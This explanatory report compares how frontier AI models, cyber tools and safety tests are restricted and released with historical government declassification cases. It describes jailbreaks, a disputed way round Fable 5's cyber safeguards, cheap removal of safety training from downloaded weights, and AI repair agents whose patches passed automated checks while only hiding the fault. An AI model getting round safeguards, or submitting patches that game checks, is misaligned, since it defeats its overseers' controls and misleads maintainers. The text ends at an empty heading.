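# How dual-use AI capabilities and safety tools move from restricted to public release

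## What is restricted and what counts as release

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic launched one AI model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and released that form only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

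This kind of split is older than AI. Governments restricted nuclear research, the accurate GPS signal, strong encryption and detailed satellite images, and later loosened or lifted those limits. With AI, a company usually has the technology first, and the wait for public release can be short. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class as Fable 5, two months before the public got Fable 5. Both were frontier models, among the most capable in existence at the time.

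### Dual-use, and why cyber is the hard case

A technology is dual-use if it is useful for civilian or protective purposes and also for causing harm. US export law uses the term more narrowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most export controls, defines a dual-use item in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013) as one that has civil applications but can also be used for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that the stricter arms rules leave out.

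Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access* that AI models are dual-use in two ways. People can use a model as it stands for good or bad ends, and they can alter a model built only for good ends to serve bad ones. A developer worried about misuse has to deal with both.

The two uses are hardest to separate in cyber capability. Suppose a model reads the code of a file-sharing program and finds a place where the program accepts a longer message than it has room for. To show that the flaw is real, the model writes a message that triggers it. The program's maintainer wants this message in order to write the repair and check that it works. An attacker wants it too, and only has to add some instructions for what happens after the break-in, which takes little further skill.

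A dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 centered on this overlap. The US government apparently believed that someone had found a way around the model's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, which defenders do every day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the method so mildly. Still, a similar dispute over a request for help making nerve gas seems very unlikely, because such requests are not a routine part of defensive work.

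Biology and chemistry have another barrier to misuse that cyber lacks. Someone with good instructions for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and some practice at the bench, while a working attack program needs no laboratory. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found it difficult to assess how far such barriers still hold people back. They also left open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI help. That depends largely on who finds a flaw first. A defender who finds it before anyone else can close it, which is the main argument for giving defenders a model early.

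### Who imposes a restriction, and how it ends

Classification protects a government's own secrets. Once officials mark information as secret, only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it until the government declassifies it.

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or knowledge, including private property, abroad or to foreign nationals, even those living in the country that sets the limit. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known US use of export control powers of its kind. It applied even though neither model was a state secret and customers were only sending questions to a company's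 computers and getting answers back, with nothing shipped. An export control ends when the government lifts it, which in this case took 18 days, according to an Anthropic notice of 30 June that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Governments sometimes lift one because of foreign availability, meaning that a comparable product exists outside their control, so exporters lose business and the limit doesn't keep the technology from anyone.

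A developer can restrict access to its model without a law requiring it to. A company that keeps a model on its own computers decides who may use it and for what, and can change those rules later. The division between Fable and Mythos began as this kind of policy and continued after the first pair of models. Under Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. The Mythos arrangement is an example of vetted access, which is open only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Several developers tie access decisions to a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which stricter rules apply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and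 Google DeepMind as companies whose safety frameworks work this way.

A model can be under restrictions from more than one source at once. Company policy restricted Mythos 5 from the start, and export control applied to it as well for part of June. US Executive Order 14409 also mixes kinds of restriction, because it applies to private models but the cyber capability threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model is classified.

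None of these restrictions can stop somebody else from building an equivalent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best freely downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. The British government's AI institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months for cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Restricting an AI model therefore only delays wider access to equivalent capabilities, perhaps not by much.

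### From a closed model to open weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and alter it. A developer can publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Alternatively, the developer can keep the file and offer hosted access, which lets people send requests to the model remotely. The provider can monitor, limit and withdraw hosted access.

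Shevlane built his account of release on this difference. Software is information that people can read and copy, but it is also a tool that they can use without seeing how it works inside. He compared access to the tool with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He used the term "structured access" for letting people use a model under controls while withholding what they would need to make their own version without the controls. Use controls determine who may do what with the model. They can be part of the software, as when a model refuses certain requests, or part of the procedure, as when a company turns away certain applicants. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from escaping the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy. The same idea applies outside AI. Laboratories that print DNA to order have to screen the orders, because a customer could want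 the sequence for a weapon.

Shevlane argued that publishing only the harmless parts does not work for this kind of knowledge, because people know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it as they please. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who did not find substitute code online could not generate any text, while those who did could use the model fully.

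*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the choices in between into six steps. The table lists each step and what it means for users and the provider. An API (application programming interface) lets other programs send requests to the model.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the provider can see | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's staff, or some of them | All use | There is nothing to undo |
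| Gradual or staged | A growing circle of users, or everyone but with weaker versions first | Depends on the form of access at each stage | Only until a stage includes the weights |
| Hosted, through an app or website | Anyone with an account, or approved users only | Requests and answers | Yes |
| Hosted, through an API | The same, and the customers of products that others build on it | Requests and answers, and any retraining that the API allows | Yes |
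| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware, or approved applicants at first | Very little after the download | No |
| Fully open: weights, data and code | Anyone with the hardware, who can also study or repeat the training | Very little after the download | No |

Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it is a timetable rather than a state like the other steps. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms between releases. OpenAI released the weights for each size, so it could pause between stages but could not undo a release. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access for this reason, and also because a smaller model is worse at all tasks, including harmless ones. A developer may also lose control of the timetable. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion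 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

Solaiman treated vetting as a separate choice, since a provider can open a model to the public or gate it, admitting only approved users, whether the model is hosted or downloadable. Mythos 5 is hosted and gated. Gating works much better with hosting because the provider can close the account of an approved user who shares a password. An approved researcher who has downloaded the weights can pass the file to a colleague, and the developer may never find out. Solaiman called gated downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism but acknowledged that they still create some barrier.

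The most important distinction is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. A host can limit the number of requests, look for suspicious patterns, fix a weak safeguard overnight, ban a user or retire the model. Toh and Jain observe that a developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded. Anthropic keeps all traffic for its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for downloaded copies because it doesn't receive their traffic. Websites that distribute models can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have.

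Even hosted access cannot be fully undone, because withdrawing it stops only future use. Any working attack code that a user has already saved remains, as does any rival model trained on the hosted model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

Not everyone who can download a model can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguished availability from access in practice. They calculated that running the largest version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Small models that imitate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. The expense keeps hobbyists away from the biggest models, but it is a poor defence against a well-funded criminal group, which can rent the same chips.

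The same lack of control gives open weights real advantages. Researchers can inspect the model, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and people who could never pay for the training can adapt a model to a language with few speakers. Critics of structured access add that it concentrates power in companies with commercial interests. Shevlane replied that governments could set the rules for access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He also argued that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say over what others do. That seems right, but it hardly justifies leaving decisions about use to the company, and Shevlane himself thought that only a wider framework of governance would give more people a say. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define access tiers.

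### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Some are behaviors that the developer trains into the model, such as refusing to help build a bomb. Others are separate from the model, such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. On Fable 5, when a classifier detects a forbidden topic, the main model does not respond. Monitoring catches some of the misuse that gets through.

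A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Most jailbreaks are narrow and yield a little forbidden help in particular circumstances, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. It also said that preventing them completely is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

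Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can delete any external classifier and retrain the model to stop refusing. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. In another experiment they cite, researchers did much the same to a closed model through an API that let customers retrain it, so hosting a model does not always prevent this. But a host can notice the retraining and cut the customer off. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, so a safety test of the model covers only the published version and reveals little about the altered copies that other people will run.

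### Safety tools

A safety tool is a test, classifier, detector, monitor or standard for finding or reducing a technology's risks. Examples include a set of hacking exercises that measures a model's cyber skill, the classifiers on Fable 5 and a program that recognises AI-made images. There are often good reasons not to publish such tools immediately, even though they exist to prevent harm.

A test for dangerous knowledge can contain that knowledge. To learn whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen, examiners need questions about the steps at which novices fail. They also need the correct answers, which amount to a guide to the hardest parts of the work. Similarly, a hacking test may include working attacks as reference solutions, and jailbreaks collected to test safeguards can also be used to bypass them.

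Publication can also make a tool less useful, even when it contains nothing dangerous. If test questions end up in the training data of later models, those models' scores rise even if their abilities don't, a problem researchers call data contamination. Publishing a classifier lets attackers try thousands of wordings on their own copy, where the provider can't see them, and use only a successful one on the real system.

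Safety tools can also be released in steps. Their makers can publish a method but withhold the test questions, share the questions with vetted laboratories, or keep the tool and let others use it through them. Shevlane described a similar arrangement for outside researchers studying a private model, in which the researcher submits an analysis program, the developer runs it on the model, and the researcher gets only the results. A testing body could likewise keep its questions private and return a score to the developer.

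## How governments declassify technology

Governments release secret technology by declassifying information about it, such as reports, designs, photographs or the fact that it exists. In the United States, an executive order sets the rules for most national security secrets, and a separate law covers nuclear ones.

### The ordinary route

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009), which the Congressional Research Service (2025) still treated as the governing order, requires an official who classifies information to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The official must also set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. If the official can't determine an earlier date, the default is 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Only material that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction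 can get a longer term when it is first classified.

Officials are supposed to declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standard for secrecy. The decision belongs to the person who classified it, that person's successor or supervisor, or someone the agency has authorized in writing. Employees and contractors with access to the information can challenge a classification they think is improper. Outsiders can request a "mandatory declassification review" by describing a document well enough for the agency to find it. If the agency refuses, they can appeal within the agency and then to a panel of officials from several departments and the National Archives. If the panel rules against the agency, its head can appeal to the President, and the information stays secret during that appeal.

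Information generally stays classified while its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. In exceptional cases, an agency head may release it anyway because the public interest outweighs the damage. The Congressional Research Service points out that the executive order on classification does not define "public interest", and this exception gives nobody a right to sue. Officials may not keep information secret to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. A leak does not declassify information, so something published in a newspaper may still be formally secret.

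Reviewers can release part of a document and black out the rest. If the document contains another agency's secrets, they have to refer it to that agency, which takes time. Even after declassification, another law may allow the government to withhold the document.

Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of their 25th year, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an agency claims one of nine exemptions. Several exemptions protect technology, including information that would weaken US codes, impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon, expose current vulnerabilities in infrastructure or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Most exempt records become public at 50 years. Human sources and weapon design concepts can stay secret until 75 years, and keeping anything secret for longer requires the appeals panel's approval.

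### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act classes nuclear secrets as Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy. Such data are "born classified", meaning they are secret from the start without an official deciding to classify them. They are also exempt from automatic declassification after 25 years, because the law requires someone to decide that publication is safe.

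How the law words that decision has made a large difference, as Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*. The 1946 Act let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Army, release only what it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little, so this test was very hard to pass. In 1954 Congress changed the test to whether publication posed an "undue risk", and from April 1955 the AEC released most of what it knew about civilian reactors. The Secretary of Energy now makes these decisions. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles any dispute.

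### The Tolman Committee

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a general account of the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the atomic bomb. Officials thought releasing selected information would make it easier to protect the rest, according to the Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. But scientists wanted more freedom to publish, and contractors pressed the Army to release reports of their wartime work. In November General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked his scientific adviser Richard Tolman for a declassification policy. Tolman's committee, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, sent its first report on 17 November.

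The committee listed eight reasons for releasing information. Six were progress in general science, general technology, military and nonmilitary nuclear science, and military and nonmilitary nuclear technology. The other two were that people outside the project already largely knew the information, and that they could easily get it through theory or minor experiments. The three reasons against release were that it would jeopardise US military security, weaken the US position in international discussions, or jeopardise US patents.

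Quist records that the committee considered and rejected another reason for release, that the information "cannot be kept secret". The eighth reason is similar but stricter, since it is much harder to show that competent people could work out a secret now than to predict that it will get out some day. A rule based on that prediction might have released nearly everything.

The members doubted that hiding scientific information could strengthen the country for long. They accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty. They sorted the project's topics into those to release immediately, those to consider for release and those to keep secret. President Truman approved the policy in March 1946.

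Under the procedure that followed, the director of the laboratory that had produced a document reviewed it first, followed by an expert in its field, called a Responsible Reviewer. If they agreed to release it, a district officer made the final decision, but if they disagreed, a senior reviewer decided. At first the Army blocked anything that the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. After scientists objected, the Army gave more weight to the reviewers' judgment.

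By the end of 1946 the reviewers had released about 500 documents, which many scientists outside the project dismissed as insignificant. The next year, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed about 1,200 documents for the AEC and recommended releasing more than 1,000. The small number of releases in 1946 was therefore probably due more to setting up the system than to strict criteria. The committee's own reports stayed secret until the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

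The AEC later summed up the choice as whether release would help the US nuclear programme more than a potential enemy's. By 1960 it had released nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium to benefit the power industry, although Quist notes that the same technology is used to separate plutonium for weapons. Harm of this kind is hard to trace to a particular release, since a government that built a bomb with help from published reports would have little reason to disclose it.

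### Laser guide stars

Turbulence in the air blurs the view of telescopes on the ground. Adaptive optics corrects the blur by measuring how the air distorts the light of a bright star and bending a flexible mirror to cancel the distortion, many times a second. The star has to be very close in the sky to the telescope's target. For visible light, less than 1% of the sky has a suitable star, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992).

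In a classified 1981 proposal to the Pentagon's research agency, Julius Feinleib, who worked for a Massachusetts optics company, suggested making an artificial star by focusing a laser in the lower atmosphere. The next year the physicist Will Happer proposed lighting up a layer of sodium atoms at an altitude of at least 90 kilometres, which would allow more accurate corrections on large telescopes. The military wanted to photograph objects in space and aim laser weapons through the air. The value to astronomy was obvious too, and some people at the 1982 meeting where Happer's idea came up regretted that they couldn't tell astronomers about it.

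Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, independently published the same basic idea in 1985. In 1987 Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner of the University of Illinois began experiments, not knowing that an Air Force group under Robert Fugate had tested an artificial star in 1983. The principle was now public, but the evidence that it worked stayed secret until 1991. Public-key encryption was also invented in secret and then rediscovered in open research.

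Researchers inside the secret programme pushed for release because they saw that astronomers were about to repeat their work and that taxpayers would pay for it twice. The Cold War was also ending, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme, had cancelled the ground-based laser project that much of the research belonged to. Fugate thought that release would probably have been impossible without the political change. Release still took about a year. William Thompson, a technical adviser at the Air Force's Phillips Laboratory, had to write a new classification guide that satisfied the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department.

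In May 1991 Fugate showed his results to nearly 400 astronomers in Seattle, and Duffner's *Revolutionary Imaging* recounts that many were stunned by how much the military had already done. The military teams then helped astronomers build their own systems. Laird Thompson, whose experiments had repeated the secret work, estimated in *Adaptive Optics in Astronomy* that astronomers could expect advanced laser-guided systems five to ten years sooner than they had anticipated. His estimate suggests how long secrecy had delayed them, although publication in 1982 might not have saved a full decade, since astronomers would still have needed money and suitable lasers.

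The release covered much of the work, but not all. Differences between military and astronomical needs may have made it easier to decide what to withhold. A system that tracks a satellite in low orbit has to react 10 to 100 times faster than one that observes stars, so astronomers could do without some of the most demanding military components.

### CORONA

CORONA was the first American series of photographic spy satellites. From 1960 to 1972, the satellites photographed the Soviet Union and much of the rest of the world, then dropped the film in capsules that aircraft caught in mid-air. The clearest images showed details about 6 feet across. In 1972, the US considered declassifying the programme to demonstrate that it could check Soviet compliance with a new arms control treaty. The CIA made a film about the programme but did not show it to the public until 1995.

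The push that succeeded began in 1992. Al Gore, then a senator, wanted the images for environmental research, and the CIA's director, Robert Gates, set up a task force to study their release. The task force found that releasing images from these obsolete satellites posed no threat to national security. Ruffner's *CORONA and the Intelligence Community* describes the objections that followed. The US would have to admit that it had photographed friendly countries for decades. Some images showed the United States itself and might raise fears of domestic spying. Releasing the images would also reveal how the satellites and cameras worked. The hardest objection to resolve was whether agencies that released these images could still refuse freedom-of-information requests about newer satellites.

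In June 1994 government lawyers advised that only the President could declassify a satellite system, which stopped the effort for months. Gore, by then Vice President, took the matter up in the White House. President Clinton signed *Executive Order 12951* on 22 February 1995. It gave the agencies 18 months to transfer the images from CORONA and two related programmes, ARGON and LANYARD, to the National Archives, with copies for the US Geological Survey (USGS). The order also required the CIA's director to review images from later systems.

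The order declassified only the images, not the intelligence reports based on them. For a book of CORONA documents, a team spent two weeks checking some 350 pages line by line for code words, cover stories, financial details, and information from human sources or intercepted messages. Ruffner then blacked out whatever still needed protection, and CIA lawyers and senior officials reviewed the whole book before its release in May 1995.

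The collection holds more than 860,000 images, according to USGS's *Declassified Satellite Imagery*. Images that have already been scanned are free to download, and having another frame scanned costs $30. The images show the land before civilian satellites began to record it, which makes them valuable for measuring long-term change. *The potential of historical spy-satellite imagery to support research in ecology* (Munteanu et al., 2024) recommends using them to extend ecological and conservation studies back to the 1960s. Researchers have used them to study abandoned farmland in Eastern Europe. The archaeologist Jason Ur found traces of Bronze Age routes and Assyrian irrigation in them, Artnet News reported.

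The case for keeping newer satellites secret was stronger. Studeman (1995), in *ADCI Speech 2/24/95*, argued as the CIA's acting director that the more an adversary knows about a system in use, the faster and more cheaply it can find countermeasures. This argument also delayed the release of images from GAMBIT and HEXAGON, two successors to CORONA, after their missions had ended. Richelson (2012), in *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations*, found that the main obstacle was the sharpness of the two systems' best images, which were sharper than those from the new commercial satellites. Some officials also objected to releasing pictures of Israel. The agency that ran the satellites proposed a broad release in 1997. In 2002 the government released images from an early GAMBIT camera, except those of Israel, and from HEXAGON's mapping camera. Most details of the programmes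 stayed secret until 2011.

### What prompted release

Civilian value contributed to declassification in all three cases, but it was not enough on its own. Physicists saw how laser guide stars could help astronomy nine years before the Pentagon released its work on them, and CORONA's film had the same scientific potential in the 1970s as when it was released in 1995. Independent rediscovery was not enough either, since Foy and Labeyrie published six years before the Pentagon's release. Rediscovery mainly helped insiders who already wanted release, because it made continued secrecy look wasteful.

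A drop in the military risk of release seems to have mattered more. The Tolman Committee began work after Japan's surrender. Laser guide stars were declassified as the Cold War ended and a weapons project closed, and CORONA was declassified long after better satellites had replaced it. If a technology is still militarily important, has no successor, and the country faces an active rival, release would probably take much longer, however useful the technology is to civilians.

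### Where the process breaks down

Agencies often keep secrets that no longer protect anything. Until 1996, the US would not confirm which rocket launches carried its spy satellites, although outsiders could usually tell from the launch site and orbit. Richelson reports that officials eventually concluded this secrecy was costly and undermined respect for the classification system. Agencies have also kept secrets for worse reasons. In 1947 and 1948, Atomic Energy Commission officials blocked the release of documents about radiation experiments on people, citing possible lawsuits and embarrassment. The current executive order on classification forbids secrecy for such reasons, but someone with access still has to notice the abuse and challenge it.

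Review is also slow. The satellite programmes that Richelson lists were declassified at least 22 years after they ended. The longest wait on his list was for QUILL, a radar satellite that flew once in 1964 and remained secret until 2012, when a single freedom-of-information request led to its release. Another programme, POPPY, was declassified eight years after this was first proposed. Automatic deadlines have helped only partly. David (2007), in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, found that agencies declassified a fairly large share of the records they reviewed under the programme that President Clinton began in 1995, but they exempted many high-level documents, and the public had trouble getting access to the declassified ones. Announcing a release can even backfire. When the release of GAMBIT and HEXAGON images stalled, one official suggested that publicity had stirred up dormant opposition,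 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification of Intelligence Satellite Imagery Stalled*.

These time scales are too long for AI, since even the 10-year default far exceeds the 3 to 12 months by which the best downloadable models trail the frontier. More fundamentally, the 2009 White House order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The government could classify a model built for it under contract, or its own test results on a commercial model, but most frontier models are private products. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI therefore asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains.

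Under US nuclear law, the classified category called Restricted Data can include information that private researchers generate without any government help. The Energy Department ordered a review of its secrecy rules in 1990, and the working group eventually recommended excluding such information, according to Quist. A similar law for AI would be drastic, because it could make a company's model secret as soon as the company had trained it.

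## How agency-built tools and safety tests reach the public

Researchers could use the CORONA photographs as they were once they became public, but software takes more work. An agency that wants to publish a program has to settle who owns the code and check that it reveals no secrets. Afterwards, someone has to keep the program running on computers the agency doesn't control. Some tools start out secret and go through a review much like declassification. For others, an agency pays for the work on the condition that the makers publish the tool.

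### Ghidra

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect US government systems, spent about 20 years developing a program called Ghidra. Most commercial software is distributed as machine code, which processors can run but people can hardly read. Ghidra turns machine code back into something closer to what the programmer wrote, a process called reverse engineering. The tool is dual-use because defenders use it to work out what malware does, while attackers can use it to look for flaws in products whose source code is private.

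The NSA widened access to Ghidra, its reverse-engineering tool, in steps. The tool was classified at first, according to CyberScoop's *NSA puts ‘Ghidra,’ its reverse-engineering tool for malware...*. Military analysts and contractors then used it in sensitive but unclassified settings, and the agency released it to the public in March 2019. Its existence was already known by then because a large leak of intelligence files had mentioned it, according to Security Affairs' *NSA releases the source code of the GHIDRA reverse engineering framework*.

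The security review of Ghidra was slow. In *NSA Researchers Talk Development, Release of Ghidra SRE Tool*, Sheridan (2019) reported that two people had checked each line of code before publication, and CyberScoop put the total at more than 1.2 million lines. Work that US federal employees do as part of their jobs has no copyright in the United States. Under the NSA licence notice, their code is therefore public domain there and covered by the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in other countries. Outside programmers who contribute code must also offer it under an open licence.

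Ghidra's main commercial rival, IDA Pro, cost thousands of dollars a year, and its maker screened buyers in a way that Dark Reading's *InfoSec Community Excited as NSA Releases Ghidra 9.0 to the Public* called intrusive. The NSA gave away, without vetting, a kind of tool that a private company sold only to approved customers. The first public version had no debugger, which lets an analyst watch a program as it runs. The agency added one in version 10.0, so the debugger may have been unfinished rather than secret. The release revealed how NSA analysts could take programs apart, but not which programs they had examined or what they had found.

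Rob Joyce, a senior NSA adviser, hoped that outsiders would improve Ghidra and that the public would learn more about the agency's defensive work. He had also seen students in hacking contests using pirated software because they couldn't afford to buy it. By 2023 the NSA had counted more than a million downloads, issued 26 further releases and adopted some code from outside contributors. The May change history of Ghidra (2026) shows that the agency was still updating the tool seven years after publishing it.

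### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned from the start to make the tools from its AI Cyber Challenge public. From 2023 to 2025, teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. To take part in the final or accept prize money, a team had to agree to release its system under an open-source licence.

Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The fullest account is *SoK* (2026), for which Zhang, Park and colleagues studied the teams' code and the competition's records. Several of these researchers were on the winning team, but organisers and members of other teams also contributed to the paper.

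For the scored tasks, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 real open-source projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws for the competition, because published flaws and their repairs might have been in a language model's training data. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in a project. The other 32 each concerned a particular change to the code, and eight of those changes contained no planted flaw. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention.

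A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed by producing an input that made the program crash or misbehave. It earned up to six for a repair that removed the flaw and left the program working, since a repair saves a maintainer far more time. Correctly judging whether an automated security warning was right earned up to one point. Linking the evidence about a single flaw into one report gained up to seven points if the links were right and lost up to seven if they were wrong. Late submissions of most kinds earned as little as half the points, and systems with many wrong answers lost part of their total.

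Together, the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which raised both success rates.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 repairs, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25, of which the systems repaired 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports 27 issues that engineers could reproduce, but some were not security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a document library, tell users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so they don't treat such errors as security flaws.

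DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost per success, and a success could be a proof, a repair, a judgment on a warning or a linked report, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The presentation puts total spending at $359,000, which implies roughly 2,400 successes. That is far more than the number of distinct flaws, so the average probably includes many answers to the same problem. Dividing total spending by the 43 repaired flaws gives about $8,300 each. A single user's cost per repair would be lower, because seven teams were duplicating each other's work, but still much higher than $152.

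Team Atlanta won $4 million with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability, since several systems stopped working properly during the week. One task needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the stronger systems.

Wrong repairs are a bigger problem for users of these systems. An automated check can rebuild the program, confirm that the crash is gone and run the project's own tests. Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler repair agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, and had experts read the patches that passed all these checks. The experts judged 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some hid the symptom, for instance by limiting how often an endless loop could repeat without fixing what made it endless. For the more accurate competition systems that submitted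 many patches, 16% to 21% of the patches were wrong, so a maintainer still has to read every one.

### The published systems since the final

DARPA published four of the systems when it announced the winners, and the other three followed. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found all seven "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. The teams had written them for the competition's cloud service, which no longer existed. Atlantis, the winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Some teams had added versions that ran on one computer, but nobody could easily combine one system's flaw finder with another's repair tool.

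Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a common framework that runs such systems on an ordinary machine and limits what they spend on language models. They moved Atlantis to it and found 10 previously unknown flaws in eight projects. In April 2026 the framework moved to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group within the Linux Foundation (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). The foundation also hosts FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system. According to Woeste, FuzzingBrain has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, including Ghidra, and maintainers have fixed 36 of them.

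DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. When that programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Operators of critical infrastructure have been harder to reach. Theori, which came third and now sells its system, had agreements with fewer than five operators. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, has worked with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices.

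The systems' open-source licences also don't cover the language models that the published code relies on. Those models belong to other companies, and about 94% of the teams' spending on models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone can copy Atlantis, but using it as designed means paying for hosted access and obeying the provider's rules. If a provider blocks requests about hacking, it could disable part of a tool that the government paid to make public. An open-weight model would avoid this problem, but only one team used open models in the final.

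DARPA gained evidence that the approach works and left it to others to maintain the software. The main information withheld was about real flaws, which the people coordinating the reports disclosed privately to maintainers and kept from the public until a fix was out or, usually, 90 days had passed. DARPA had promised to publish the competition's data within weeks, but some of it had still not been officially released when Zhang and colleagues wrote their 2026 analysis.

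Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt the published systems, but argue that the systems help defenders more because they repair flaws as well as find them. That may be true for projects whose maintainers respond quickly. It is less convincing for a water company or a hospital that doesn't run the tools and is slow to install fixes, since attackers can search for flaws without its permission.

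### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published its testing framework Inspect in May 2024. According to Interoperable Europe, the framework has three main parts: a dataset of test questions and target answers, a "solver" that puts the questions to a model, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Its MIT licence lets anyone use and alter the software with very few conditions.

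AISI wanted to build trust and involve more people in testing, according to OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). A shared framework also makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. AISI has since counted more than 240 contributors. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework, partly because Inspect already had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. AISI has also published a collection of ready-made tests, including most of the ones developers commonly report scores on.

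AISI could release Inspect fairly easily because the test questions are separate from the software that runs them. A government can use the public framework with a private dataset and still benefit when outsiders improve the framework.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

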